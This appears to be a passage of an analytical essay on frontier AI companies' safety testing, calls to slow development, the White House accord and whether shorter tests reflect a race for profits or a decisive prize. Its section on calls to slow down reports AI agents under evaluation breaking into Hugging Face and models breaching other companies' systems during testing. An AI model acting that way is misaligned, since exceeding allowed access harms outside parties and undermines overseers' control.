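Some safety work grew over the same period. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added stricter protections against the model's use in making biological and similar weapons because it could not rule out that the model needed them. According to CNAS, Anthropic announced in April 2026 that its Mythos model had found a dangerous number of unknown software flaws, and it withheld the model from public release. Selected partners had been using Mythos to find and fix flaws. Epoch AI reports that 21 organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws in June, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. Whether or not Mythos found most of these flaws, the delay had a clear purpose, and Anthropic accepted it while it had the strongest system of its kind.

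### The calls to slow down

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The next month, Meta became the third large AI developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*). These incidents show that testing can itself cause harm, so longer testing improves safety only if the company can contain the system.

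By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed the petition, which urges the American government to support an international effort to pace AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a growing agreement that a slowdown might soon be necessary but that no company could risk slowing down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, went a little further. He said that no lab could responsibly continue at maximum speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the companies shared safety standards (quoted in Sloan, *Pacing consensus*, 2026).

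Amodei published his essay on September 12. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Amodei's three-step plan would slow progress without halting it.

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this whatever its rivals did.
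2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

The evaluators would make the later steps easier to check, which is why Fudenberg and Koh suggest them too.

Amodei thinks that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger. But he also says that the lead over China limits how far democracies can slow down without an agreement. If that lead is seven months, as it has been on average, the companies would use it up before gaining even one year. His plan therefore seems to need either a deal with China or a longer American lead, which he hopes to protect with controls on chip exports.

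OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. Basu reports that the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and audits, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. President Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Gan points out that it has no penalties and no limit on speed. Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start".

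On the same day, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Altman had said earlier that month that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do. Waiting is costly if private money is harder to raise, but OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. The company can also delay a share sale without delaying a model.

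### Did anyone slow down?

Public releases so far show no sign of pacing. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-6 Astra on September 3, and the model scored 169 on Epoch AI's index. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 174 on November 9. The five-point gain in 67 days equals about 27 points a year, roughly twice the average pace since September 2024. The margin of error on such scores is several points, and Anthropic may have done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before September. Still, two of the companies whose leaders had endorsed pacing released record-level models two months later, within about a week of each other.

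In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reported more progress on oversight than on limiting speed. Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November. He proposed that the law require risk assessments, tests and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement, and pacing more generally. He also wrote that Anthropic had many times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for its mission.

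In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts only part of this. He thinks Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes is left no choice by circumstances. He also objects that when a company leads by example on safety while racing to build stronger AI, it encourages its rivals to do both.

Other critics doubt the motive for pacing. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when its chief executive asked everyone to slow down. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that spending billions on ever larger models may not be the best sales pitch. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace without waiting for the government. If they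 didn't, he wrote, their statements would look like an attempt to capture the regulators or influence the election.

Sacks's challenge is a fair test of whether companies will slow down alone, but it reveals little about their sincerity, since a company in a prisoner's dilemma may want everyone to slow down and still refuse to go first.

### What would tell the two accounts apart?

If AI companies compete for temporary profits, the time they spend testing each model should be short when a rival is close and grow again when a company pulls ahead. If they compete for one prize, testing time should shrink as a decisive system seems nearer.

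A decline in safety work over several years would not by itself show which race AI companies are running. In the testing model, fast-growing profits can also shorten tests when no finish is near. Situations in which the two accounts predict different things would help distinguish them.

| Situation | Competing for temporary profits | Competing for one prize |
|---|---|---|
| Rival close, decisive system far off | Short tests | Long tests |
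| Rival close, decisive system near | Short tests | Very short tests or none |
| Rival far behind, decisive system near | Long tests | Depends on whether the rival could still win |

Only the first row separates the accounts clearly. The short tests of 2024 and 2025 seem to belong in that row, because companies were overtaking each other every few weeks or months but AI was not yet doing much of the work of building its successors. A company racing for a distant prize would have had little to gain from rushing GPT-4o out a day before a rival's conference, while one trying to win customers and attention that month had a good reason to do it.

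This favours the temporary-profits account, at least for those years. However, the evidence is a few launches, mostly by OpenAI, and press reports that rely largely on unnamed sources. The conclusion also depends on what the companies believed. If OpenAI's directors already thought in 2024 that every lead would help them win a decisive prize later, the decisive system did not seem far off to them.

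Later episodes are weaker evidence of which race AI companies are running. GPT-4's long tests in 2023 fit both accounts, because OpenAI was far ahead and a decisive system seemed distant. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra came out when rivals were close and several leaders thought automated research was near, so both accounts predict short tests for them.

The case of Mythos fits either kind of race. Anthropic thought it might be six to twelve months ahead of many competitors and was able to hold the model back, as a race for temporary profits would allow. But a company racing to automate research could also keep a model from its customers for months without losing ground, as long as its own researchers used it every day. CNAS warns that such internal use is hard for outsiders to see and can hide dangerous behaviour. A final sprint might therefore take place entirely inside the companies, and the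 dates of public releases would not reveal it.

A better test would need four dates for every important model: when training ended, when staff began to use it, when evaluators got access and when customers did. Embedded evaluators could record all four. Researchers could then combine these dates with a measure of the gap between companies to see whether testing recovers when a company gets ahead, and whether internal use keeps moving earlier relative to testing.

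### Other reasons for shorter tests

Tests may have become faster. If AI had sped up testing eightfold, matching the increase in the code that Anthropic's engineers ship, the work that took 26 weeks for GPT-4 would take a little over three weeks. That is still much longer than the days that evaluators reportedly had in 2025, and the eightfold figure is from a later period.

Companies also release more models, each a smaller step. If GPT-4 represented a year's progress and its successors came every seven weeks, 26 weeks of testing for GPT-4 would be equivalent, in proportion to progress, to 3.5 weeks for each successor. A company that tested each one for 26 weeks would have nearly four models in testing at any time.

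Neither explanation alone accounts for a fall from six months to less than a week, but both together would, since 3.5 weeks of work done eight times as fast takes about three days. So a short test by itself is poor evidence of corner-cutting. But the combined explanation assumes that smaller steps need fewer tests, and some dangers need the same check every time. It also doesn't explain why evaluators complained about the pace in 2025.

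Government pressure makes the record for 2026 harder to interpret. In May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department test early versions of their models before release, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*. In June, the department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for a few weeks. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, sees this as an implicit threat to every developer and argues that the government's testing programme is voluntary in name only. In August, the White House decided not to publish its framework for vetting models, according to Forlini's *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026).

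A company that waits longer before a release in late 2026 may therefore be waiting for officials, regardless of how far ahead it is or what it expects to win. Because the framework is secret, outsiders can't easily tell which part of a delay the company chose.
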